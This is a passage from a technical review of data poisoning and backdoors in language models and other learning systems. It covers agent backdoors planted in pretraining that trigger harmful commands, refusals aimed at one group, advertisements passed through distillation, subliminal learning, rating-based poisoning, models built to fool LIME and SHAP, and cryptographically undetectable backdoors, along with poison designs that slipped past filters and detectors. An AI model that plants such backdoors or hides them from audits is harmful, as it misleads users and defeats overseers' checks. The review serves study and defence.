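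The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models only on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on general and command-line tasks, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning in which a program checked the models' commands and rewarded correct ones.

Hu's group tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was a kind of ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, so the attacker would have nothing more to do after planting the poison. The ordinary trigger worked equally well on examples that had not appeared in the poison, so the models had learned the general pattern.

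The researchers also compared two styles of poison. Documents that stated the association as a fact in plain prose worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, which had little effect. This is perhaps because post-training changes how a model responds in conversation without correcting the association it has learned. A filter that looks for text resembling conversations would miss the more effective version. The next table gives the results for the prose documents after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

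| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu's group emphasises the best-of-32 measure, for which they ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't mind which user falls victim, but the single-try figure is the relevant one for a user who makes one request.

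The two measures together also show how uneven the backdoor is. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The measured figure was 10.5%, so successes must cluster on certain prompts or in certain training runs. Most prompts with the rare trigger did not produce the command in any of the 32 tries.

The results also varied widely between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the best-of-32 rate ranged from 24% to 84%. At 4 billion parameters it stayed between 88% and 97%, so the finding for the largest model is much more reliable.

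Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After post-training, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries on prompts without a trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A test straight after pretraining would also have been unreliable, because clean post-training made this backdoor easier to activate. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger produced the command on 30% of prompts after pretraining and on 92% once fine-tuning had taught the model the format in which agents receive requests.

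All three models were weak agents. Even the largest produced exactly the expected command in only about 12% of ordinary test tasks. The test also counted commands in the agents' output without running them, although a second language model judged that more than 90% would have worked.

### Less poison in the agent experiments

Hu and colleagues report that the backdoor persisted when poison made up only 0.0005% of the tokens, or one in 200,000. This was a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents. After all the post-training, the best-of-32 rate was 1.4% and the single-try rate was 0.07%. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the effect was probably real but very small.

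A run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, with a best-of-32 rate of 0.8%. Hu's group attributes the difference to chance.

The researchers also tested 250 documents, the number that had been enough to make models produce gibberish. They tried the rare trigger on the two smaller models and the ordinary trigger on all three, and the attack failed completely in all five runs. Learning to produce a specific command in the right context is harder than learning to produce gibberish, so it may need far more examples. These models had also been through full post-training, which Souly's had not.

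Neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned documents predicts the other results well. Hu's group trained models of all three sizes on data that included 50,000 documents with the rare trigger. The size of each training set was roughly proportional to the size of the model.

| Parameters | Poison rate, by tokens | At least one success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
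| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The middle result is more than twice as high as any of the three runs of the same model at a poison rate of 0.1%, which suggests that a single run can be very misleading. With only one run per size, this table can't show whether the count or the percentage matters for agents.

Because developers can't guarantee clean pretraining data, Hu's group recommends limiting what the finished agent may do. An owner can run it in an isolated environment, give it few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These controls work regardless of the trigger, and they would also stop a harmful command that came from prompt injection.

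### Poison and general quality

Poison may also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this general damage. Their results do not concern backdoors. They measured damage as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model − 1

Here ε is the poison rate. In their pretraining runs the damage roughly followed a power law,

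Δ ≈ C × ε^a

in which the exponent a was not a whole number. That is surprising, because a standard argument predicts an exponent of 2.

The argument starts with a clean model at the minimum of its loss, where small changes to the parameters make almost no difference. A little poison shifts the minimum by an amount proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth curve, the height rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². For a model with one parameter, if h is the curvature at the minimum and g is the slope that the poison adds there, then

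shift = −ε × g / h

damage = ½ × h × shift² = ε² × g² / (2h)

A model that only estimates an average shows the same effect. Suppose the clean values average 0 and the attacker adds values of 10. At a poison rate of 1%, the estimate moves to 0.1 and the squared error rises by 0.01. Doubling the rate to 2% moves the estimate to 0.2 and raises the squared error by 0.04, four times as much.

Halder and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth model at a well-defined minimum can produce only whole-number exponents, normally 2. A fractional exponent therefore means that at least one assumption of the proof has failed. Stopping training before it reaches the minimum isn't enough to explain a fractional exponent, because it adds only a term proportional to ε.

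Their explanation relies on rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. Suppose the training method limits the influence of any example to a level τ. A low limit discards useful information from the extreme examples and causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high limit gives the poison more influence, so that it causes an error proportional to ε × τ^γ. The constants β and γ depend on the data and the poison. The best limit balances the two errors:

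τ^(−β) = ε × τ^γ, so τ = ε^(−1/(β + γ))

Each error is then proportional to ε^(β/(β + γ)). The damage grows with the square of the error, which gives an exponent of

a = 2β / (β + γ)

This exponent is below 2 whenever γ is positive. If β equals γ, the exponent is 1, and doubling the poison only doubles the damage.

In a simplified model that Halder's group solved exactly, the exponent also depended on the amount of data per parameter. If q describes how quickly extreme values become rarer, the exponent is 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful and q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. For q = 3, these are 1.33 and 0.6. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 21 in the first case and 4 in the second, compared with 100 under the smooth theory's square law. A developer who relied on the square law could therefore badly overestimate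 how safe a low poison rate is.

Nobody sets an explicit limit τ when training a language model. Halder's group hypothesizes that finite training time acts as one, because the model never fully learns some directions in the data. The group's simulations test the simplified model more directly than they test language models. The pretraining runs also used higher poison rates than the attack studies, so the fitted law may not hold at rates such as 0.001%.

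### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Hu's group found that larger agents were more likely to keep the backdoor through post-training, whereas Graf's group found that larger models kept less of a planted preference for a company. Souly's group found little difference between model sizes, but measured the backdoor before post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more private text, but that size had no clear effect on the other attacks.

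One possible explanation is that post-training mainly removes behaviour that its examples contradict. Clean examples never contain the agent backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. Hu's group also suspects that larger models are better at retaining such a rare association through later training. A company preference has no trigger and can appear in any related conversation, so tuning can act on it. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor that made Zhang's models answer them disappeared.

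Two results count against this explanation. Product preferences remained in Zhang's models of up to 7 billion parameters, which were larger than any Graf's group tested. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived safety training.

The amount of training may also matter. In the main agent experiments, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so larger models had less training data relative to their size, from 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest to 25 for the largest. The runs that kept data roughly in proportion to size were too few and too erratic to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training.

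The effect of model size on the damage to general quality isn't simple either. Halder and colleagues found that C and a both increased with model size when models were compared at a similar point in training. Raising C increases the damage, but raising a makes the damage fall faster as the poison rate drops. For instance, if C doubled and a rose from 1 to 1.2, the larger model would be damaged more than the smaller one at poison rates above about 3% and less below that.

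All the models that these groups pretrained had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers test larger models by planting harmless backdoors at several poison rates in their own training runs and checking which still work in the finished model. This would measure whether backdoors persist through the developer's real post-training. Developers could also use the planted backdoors to test detection methods, because they would know exactly what they had planted.

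## 2025–2026: Bias planted in language models

Planted bias may never produce an answer that looks wrong, whereas a backdoor that makes a chatbot write gibberish is obvious the first time someone triggers it. If a chatbot declines to answer a man's medical question, he may attribute the refusal to caution, and a shopper may take a store recommendation in a review summary for ordinary advice. The harm depends on how often such answers occur and who gets them, which no single user can see.

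An auditor can measure this bias by asking the model the same questions twice, changing only the group, and comparing how often each kind of answer appears. Small gaps take many more questions to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model refuses 10% of questions about one group and 5% about another, a standard test needs about 430 questions for each group. The auditor also has to guess which group to test. The attacks on loan and bail models mostly concerned race or gender, which auditors often check, but an attacker can equally well target graduates of one university or members of one profession.

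### Refusals aimed at one group

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained language models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen target. Their targets were men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

Of the 10,000 training examples, 8,500 were ordinary instructions with answers, 300 were safety examples and up to 1,200 were for the attack. The attack examples paired questions about the target group with polite refusals. The researchers also included the same questions about other groups with helpful answers, so that the model would learn to refuse because of the group, not the question. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model without changing its own parameters.

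At 2% poison, Llama2-7B refused 68% of questions about the targets and Llama3.1-8B refused about 72%. If an answer counts as the favourable outcome, the demographic parity differences were about 66 and 68 percentage points. Even at 12% poison, the models refused only about 2% of unrelated harmless questions. A narrower attack, such as one covering only the party's healthcare policy, needed 0.2% poison to reach a 73% refusal rate.

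The researchers then tested two applications at a 1% poisoning rate. They built a medical chatbot, ChatDoctor, on a poisoned model and trained it further on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. The chatbot refused 23% of medical questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian and very few of the same questions from other patients, a demographic parity difference of 23 points.

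The second application is a CV-screening system that summarises each CV and then scores the summary. If the model refuses to summarise a CV, its refusal lists no qualifications, so the candidate scores badly, and a recruiter who sees only the scores can't tell why. The system rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University, but 2% when the researchers changed the university's name. The researchers report a difference of 27 points, although the two rates are 25 points apart.

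### Why the defences missed the refusals

Al Mamun and colleagues argue that a refusal is easy to plant because the model already knows how to refuse. If it now refuses a share p of certain questions and the attacker wants a share α, its output probabilities have to shift by at least

D = α × ln(α / p) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α) / (1 − p))

D is 2.6 for an attack that raises refusals from 1% to 70%. It is at least 5.8 for an attack that raises a particular propaganda answer from once in 10,000 times to 70%, and more if the attacker also wants to change the wording. In an experiment with 100 questions, training a model to refuse also changed its parameters less than training it to give unfamiliar answers.

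PEFTGuard, a program that looks for signs of poisoning in an adapter's parameters, classified all ten poisoned adapters as clean, even after the researchers had trained it on adapters that refused other topics. A detector that analyses the model's internal activity caught ordinary backdoors almost every time but scored only 5–13% on the refusals. It was trained on refusals about men and tested on refusals about the Democratic Party. Discarding the half of the training data that the model fitted worst removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random. Further training on 1,000 clean examples about cricket weakened the bias but left refusal rates of 19–27%.

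The main version of the attack assumes that the attacker trains the adapter, publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face and waits for a developer to use it. This is plausible, because developers do reuse other people's adapters. But a low poison rate matters less when the attacker controls the whole training run, because nobody else sees the data. It would matter to an attacker who can only slip examples into somebody else's training set. Safety training needs only a few hundred refusals, so the developer could have someone read them all, although Al Mamun's group doubts that this is practical for large datasets.

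In federated learning, an attacker only needs to be one of the participants. When two of ten participants were dishonest, the shared model refused 91–97% of questions about the Democratic Party, despite four defences designed to exclude or outweigh poisoned updates.

### A dialect as the trigger

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tried to make a model treat people differently because of how they write. They added up to 200 questions in African American Vernacular English, each with an answer expressing a racist stereotype, to 4,000 or 15,000 clean examples. They then compared the toxicity of the model's answers to questions in this dialect and in standard American English.

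With 5% poisoned data, a model with 3 billion parameters had a toxicity score of 35.1 for the dialect and 4.5 for standard English, compared with 5.3 and 0.8 without poisoning. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 23.8 and 11.5 with the same share of poisoned data.

The other results are erratic. In four of the six poisoned settings, the larger model was less toxic towards the dialect than it had been without poison. The smaller model scored 66.1 when 200 poisoned examples made up 1.3% of the data, far higher than when the same number made up 5%. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. A toxicity filter on the training data might have removed much of the poison.

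In the study, a second language model used as a judge detected racial stereotypes even in answers with low toxicity scores. A developer who screens only for offensive wording would miss these stereotypes.

### Bias passed from teacher to student

Developers often produce a small, cheap model by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the answers of a larger "teacher". *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a bias planted in the teacher would reach the student. The attacker in the study is a contractor who can only write some of the teacher's training examples. In the main experiment, the teacher trained on 10,000 examples, and the poisoned ones worked advertisements for an invented shopping brand into otherwise correct answers.

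| Poison | Answers tested | Teacher's answers with the advertisement | Student's answers with the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 examples, all review summaries | Review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 examples, all review summaries | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50 examples from many tasks | Tasks in the student's training | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 examples from many tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

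The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% could be chance, because results varied by 7 to 10 points over three runs, but the spread to new tasks is much too large to be chance. The student probably learned to insert the advertisement more thoroughly because it was trained on far more examples of it. Only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples were poisoned, but the teacher then generated 5,000 answers for the student, and about 3,460 of them would have contained the advertisement.

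The bias also passed between the Gemma and Qwen model families in both directions, so it did not depend on the two models sharing an origin. Accuracy on standard tests hardly changed. A filter for odd text would have kept the poisoned data, because its average perplexity was 7.8, lower than the 14.1 for clean answers. A toxicity detector gave the poisoned data a score of zero, and a language model that rated examples for bias could not distinguish it from clean data.

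Chaudhari and colleagues suggest checking the training examples against rules written for each task, such as that a review summary should not recommend other products. That rule would catch this advertisement, but it's harder to write one against a summary that merely selects the facts favourable to one side.

### What makes such attacks work

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, tested different poison designs on 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make the models mention a particular year, animal, place or name in poems and stories. With the most effective design for each model, the attack worked more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12. The average success rate over all the designs in the main test was 38.8%.

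| Comparison | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples with one mention / five mentions of a fixed word | 26.0% / 57.7% |
| Answers of 100 words / 1,000 words | 33.7% / 11.4% |
| Any name from a list / any year from a list, five mentions | 12.7% / 77.9% |
| Training all parameters / only an adapter | 4.7% / 43.1% |
| Training on questions and answers / answers only | 17.7% / 38.6% |

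Model size made no significant difference. The models could generalise from a few examples when the category was well defined. The poison contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Long answers were harder to poison, perhaps because one word is a small part of a 1,000-word answer. When the attacker placed the word near the beginning of long answers, the success rate for years rose from 13% to 46%.

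The low figure for training all parameters doesn't show that it is a reliable defence. Chaudhari's group also trained all parameters in some tests, and its poison still affected between 47% and 83% of the teacher's answers on the targeted tasks. The two groups used different tasks, amounts of poison and training settings. Sun and colleagues also counted only whether a word appeared. Mentioning a year in a poem is harmless, and different factors may determine how well an attacker can plant a political slant.

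### Subliminal learning

In the distillation experiments, a person who knew what to look for could find the advertisement in the training data. In 2025 Cloud and co-workers reported that a student can also acquire a trait from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment as follows:

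1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. Train a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student may name cats much more often than before. The instruction slightly changes the probability of each digit the teacher writes, and adjusting the student's parameters to reproduce those probabilities can also change its preferences.

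Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student start from the same model. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak or absent when the adapter was very small or very large, and that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters. The system prompt, the text placed before each conversation, usually had to be the same in training and testing. With matching prompts, one student named wolves in 50% of its answers, but with no system prompt in the test it did so in only 13%, close to the original model's 9%. The group found no effect in Llama 3.1 and concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel.

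Other results suggest that "artifact" is too strong a word. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect without an adapter by training only the table that converts tokens into numbers. This worked even for models that had shown no effect under the usual method. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a modified attack that worked between different models and survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example.

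An ordinary audit of the data would not catch the hidden signal, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out. Hu, Koyejo and Potts search instead for the system prompt that best explains the data. If s* is the teacher's prompt and s is any other, the average loss of the original model on the teacher's answers is

L(s) = constant + average of KL(p(answer | s*) ‖ p(answer | s))

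KL divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are identical, so with unlimited data the teacher's own prompt fits best. In practice the search finds only an approximation, but the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists. The test used a single, simple preference, so a subtler trait might be harder to recover.

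### Ratings from ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker only a normal user's account on a system that trains on users' ratings. The attacker chooses the questions and rates the answers, but the model writes the answers. The attacker therefore needs questions to which the model gives the desired false answer about half the time. Rewarding that answer is impossible if the model never gives it and has little effect if the model always does.

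The group trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were malicious. In a test with two options, the share of false choices rose from 5% to 65% for an invented animal and from 34% to 81% for false financial news. One hundred malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%. If the operator accepted at most 20 ratings per account, the attacker would need only five accounts to submit 100.

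False claims had much less effect when the model had to answer in its own words. Under most settings it went back to its original answers, and when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the false claim about the animal in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was the exception. After the standard 200 malicious ratings, 60% of the model's programs contained the planted weakness, which switched off a check that a connection is secure. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already write than to teach it a new fact.

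The attack was far weaker when the model was trained with direct preference optimisation, reaching only about 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers, although the paper calls this comparable to the main results. The attack also depends on the company training on ratings without looking at the conversations, where the attacker's unusual prompts would be visible.

### The Pravda network

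In all these experiments, the researchers trained the models themselves. The closest thing to a test on commercial chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, so some researchers suspect that the operators publish them for the crawlers that collect text for AI companies.

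NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and licenses its data to AI companies, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways, which gave 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the answers and debunked it in about 48%. They linked to articles from the network in 56 answers.

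*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures from a small test of four chatbots. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers attribute these references to "data voids", topics on which reliable outlets have published little. If only the network has written about an obscure claim, a search will return the network's pages whether or not anyone has tried to influence AI models.

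The two results are compatible. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had spread, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to help promote it. Its 33% figure therefore shows how chatbots handle this network's claims when tested this way, but is little evidence of how often ordinary users will see them.

Neither study shows that the network changed a model's parameters. A link to a specific article is good evidence that the chatbot found it by searching while answering. An answer without a link could come from either search or training, and outsiders can't inspect the companies' training data. Auditors could ask the same questions with search switched off, and compare models whose training data ended before and after a claim first appeared. Even then, a model might have learned the claim from another site that repeated it.

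The volume of articles is also inconclusive. If they averaged 500 tokens, a year's output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token training set, before any filtering or removal of duplicates. With that share of poisoned data, the largest model in Graf's company-preference experiment retained a shift of only about three points after tuning. A company could close the route that the links demonstrate by excluding the network's sites from search results, without retraining a model.

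## 2020–2026: What validation can show about an opaque model

AI companies could probably find out whether the Pravda network changed their models, because they can search their own training data. To everyone else the models are black boxes. A model can be opaque for two unrelated reasons, and weak security is only one of them. A company with strict access controls and good records might therefore still not understand its model.

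### Opaque parameters and missing records

People can't read a neural network's rules from its parameters, and better security doesn't change that. A bank could control access to its pipeline perfectly and still not know why its model refuses an applicant.

A model is also opaque if nobody can trace how it was made. To reconstruct a training run, an investigator needs the exact version of the data, a log of changes to it, the code, the settings, the random numbers and a hash of the released file. Weak security often destroys this evidence. An intruder with broad access may delete the logs, and if people share a password, the logs don't show who made a change.

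In the earlier bank example, somebody relabelled 900 repaid loans from one postcode as defaults. The table compares two investigations, one of a neural network whose owner kept complete records and one of a simple scorecard whose owner kept none.

| Question | Neural network, complete records | Readable scorecard, no records |
|---|---|---|
| Which data trained the model? | The stored version whose hash matches | Unknown |
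| Who changed the 900 labels? | The account named in the log | Unknown |
| Does the model penalise the postcode? | A test will show it, if somebody thinks of running one | The weight shows it |
| Did the changed labels cause the penalty? | Retraining with the old labels will show it | Unknown, since real defaults would produce the same weight |
| Could the model contain a trigger nobody has guessed? | Yes | Hardly, with so few weights to read |

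Retraining is a powerful check because the investigator doesn't have to understand the model's parameters. The bank trains the network once with the altered labels and once with the original ones, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two models' decisions on the same applicants. If the refusals in the postcode disappear with the original labels, the altered labels caused them. A network's decisions also vary with the random numbers used in training, so the bank should repeat the comparison a few times. This takes little computation for a loan model, but for a large language model each repetition could take as much as the original training.

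Records matter most when an attacker has deleted data. Fendley and colleagues point out that nearly all research on poisoning language models concerns inserted or replaced text rather than deleted text. If an intruder deletes the data on good borrowers from one district, the remaining data contain no false entry to find, and only an earlier copy or a log would reveal the loss.

A supplier may also keep complete records but refuse to show them, which leaves an outside investigator no better off than if there were no records.

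### What a clean test result proves

Without records, the bank can still test the model. If the model's failure rate is p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a million tests with no failures, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than three inputs in a million.

But this holds only for inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs, and an application with a trigger doesn't.

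A tester also has no realistic chance of guessing the trigger. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible five-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 300 billion years.

The estimate assumes that exactly one sequence triggers the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A tester's odds are therefore better than one in 10²⁵. But even if a billion different sequences worked, the odds of a random sequence being one of them would be only one in 10¹⁶, so a useful search has to use information from the model itself.

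### Biased models with harmless explanations

Explanation tools are a common source of such clues. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, need only to send queries to a model. They make many altered copies of one applicant, record the model's decision on each copy, and fit a simple formula g to the decisions by minimising

Σ (f(x′) − g(x′))² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, and π gives more weight to copies that resemble the applicant. Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple. If race has a large weight in g, the tool reports that race was important to the decision.

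Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies often don't look like real people, because the tools change each value without regard to the others. A dishonest owner can exploit this with a model in two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

In the tests, f based its decisions on race or gender alone, while ψ used a harmless feature. A third model, trained on real records and altered copies, chose between the two. The tests used the COMPAS criminal records, data about crime in 1,994 US communities, and the German Credit dataset.

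| Data | Tool | Cases in which the harmless feature replaced race or gender as the most important | Real cases decided as f would decide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| US communities | SHAP | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| German Credit | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

The attack worked somewhat less well on SHAP. When ψ used two harmless features instead of one, the attack removed race from the top of SHAP's ranking in only 67% of the COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities, because SHAP tends to spread importance over several features. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

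The biased rule in the models built to fool LIME gave every favourable decision to one group, so an auditor with records of real decisions could have exposed it by counting decisions by group, without needing an explanation of the model. The attack works on a regulator who relies on explanations and never checks how the model decided actual cases. The experiment therefore supports measuring outcomes directly more strongly than it supports the view that bias in opaque models is undetectable.

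### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor doesn't change a model's decisions on ordinary cases, so counting outcomes won't find it. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether any test could. In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a model and a secret key, and anyone with the key can slightly change any input to get the answer they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

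They proved two results, which differ in what the tester may see. If the tester can only send queries, a trainer can hide a backdoor in any model with digital signatures, the technique that proves who sent an electronic message. In the loan example, the least significant digits of an application could carry a signature on the rest of it. The model checks the signature and changes its decision if it is valid. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the altered model and the original disagree. Somebody who has seen several working applications still can't make a new one. This proof doesn't cover a tester who can open the file and look for the part that checks signatures.

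The other result does cover a tester who has the complete model and its training data, but it applies to only two kinds of simple model. Both use a layer of random numbers, which the trainer draws from a distribution with a hidden pattern instead of the prescribed distribution. To find the pattern, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. For models based on random Fourier features, the problem is continuous learning with errors, which is related to problems on lattices. For networks with one hidden layer, the problem is sparse principal component analysis. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and if somebody found a fast method of solving them, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the pattern stays hidden.

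The theorem is consistent with some backdoors being detectable, and Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures found many real ones. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other popular training methods allow backdoors that survive full inspection, so they did not prove that such backdoors are possible in today's language models. They also assumed that the attacker controls the training run. They thought an attacker who only poisoned the data would probably fail to make the backdoor undetectable, given results such as those on spectral signatures.

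Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes this suspicion more precise for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can run the same training to get an equally accurate detector. If the rule that separates the two kinds of input is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's model could not have learned it either, so the backdoor never worked.

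Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the reconstruction became more successful as the attack did. Neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be as hard as a cryptographic problem.

The result offers a bank limited reassurance, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger and a bank that doesn't suspect an attack has none. Kaneko's proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule but not detecting that a model has one. It also excludes attackers who write the parameters directly, tamper with the random numbers or craft the poisoned inputs around a secret.

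A bank may be able to prevent a backdoor that it couldn't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers for training and require a mathematical proof that the contractor ran the agreed algorithm. Producing the proof takes the contractor considerably more work than the training. The customer must also know which algorithm to ask for, and many banks hire a contractor because they lack that knowledge.

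Two remedies that take less effort, further training and adding random noise to each input, are less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. Noise can disrupt a trigger, but the bank has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a trigger that withstands it.

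### Guarantees from voting

For some models the owner can prove that a limited amount of poison made no difference to a decision. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by training many models and letting them vote:

1. Calculate a number from each training example alone, and use it to assign the example to one of k groups.
2. Train one model on each group, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random numbers.
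3. Give each new case to all k models and take the most common answer.

Adding or deleting one training example changes one group, so it affects one model and at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The number of added or deleted examples that the answer is certain to withstand is therefore

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

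where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. Suppose 250 models vote on a loan, 150 for approval and 100 for refusal. After 24 poisoned examples the worst possible result is 126 to 124, and the bank still approves the loan. A 25th could produce a tie, so the guarantee is 24, or 25 if ties count as approvals.

Altering a record counts as one deletion and one addition, which may affect two groups, so the same vote withstands only 12 altered records. The bank doesn't need clean data to calculate the guarantee. If its present data differ from the clean data by no more than the certified number of changes, training on the clean data would have given the same answer.

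The price is accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data.

| Images | Number of models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or deleted examples that at least half of the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
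| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models raises the largest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but beyond some point the models become so poor that their votes spread across different answers. On the photographs, nine examples are about 0.02% of the training set. The vote is 70% accurate, compared with 92–93% for the ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues trained.

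The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn visual features from all the pictures, without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached an accuracy of 89% on the photographs, and the classifications of at least half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. The guarantee doesn't cover tampering with the training run by a contractor. A certified answer can still be wrong or unfair, because the vote will reproduce any prejudice in the bank's old loans.

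### Why language models can't vote this way

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To guarantee protection against that many, a developer would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. If the 260 billion training tokens of Souly's largest model were split among them, each would get about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. Models that small write badly and would seldom all agree.

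The developer could instead train each model on its own 260 billion tokens, but this would take 130 trillion tokens and 501 times the computing power. Either way, all 501 models would have to run for every answer.

Text is also harder to vote on than a loan decision, because two models can agree completely but word their answers differently, which splits the vote. The models could vote on one token at a time, but then a 500-token answer involves 500 votes, and the attacker may only need to change the result of the closest one.

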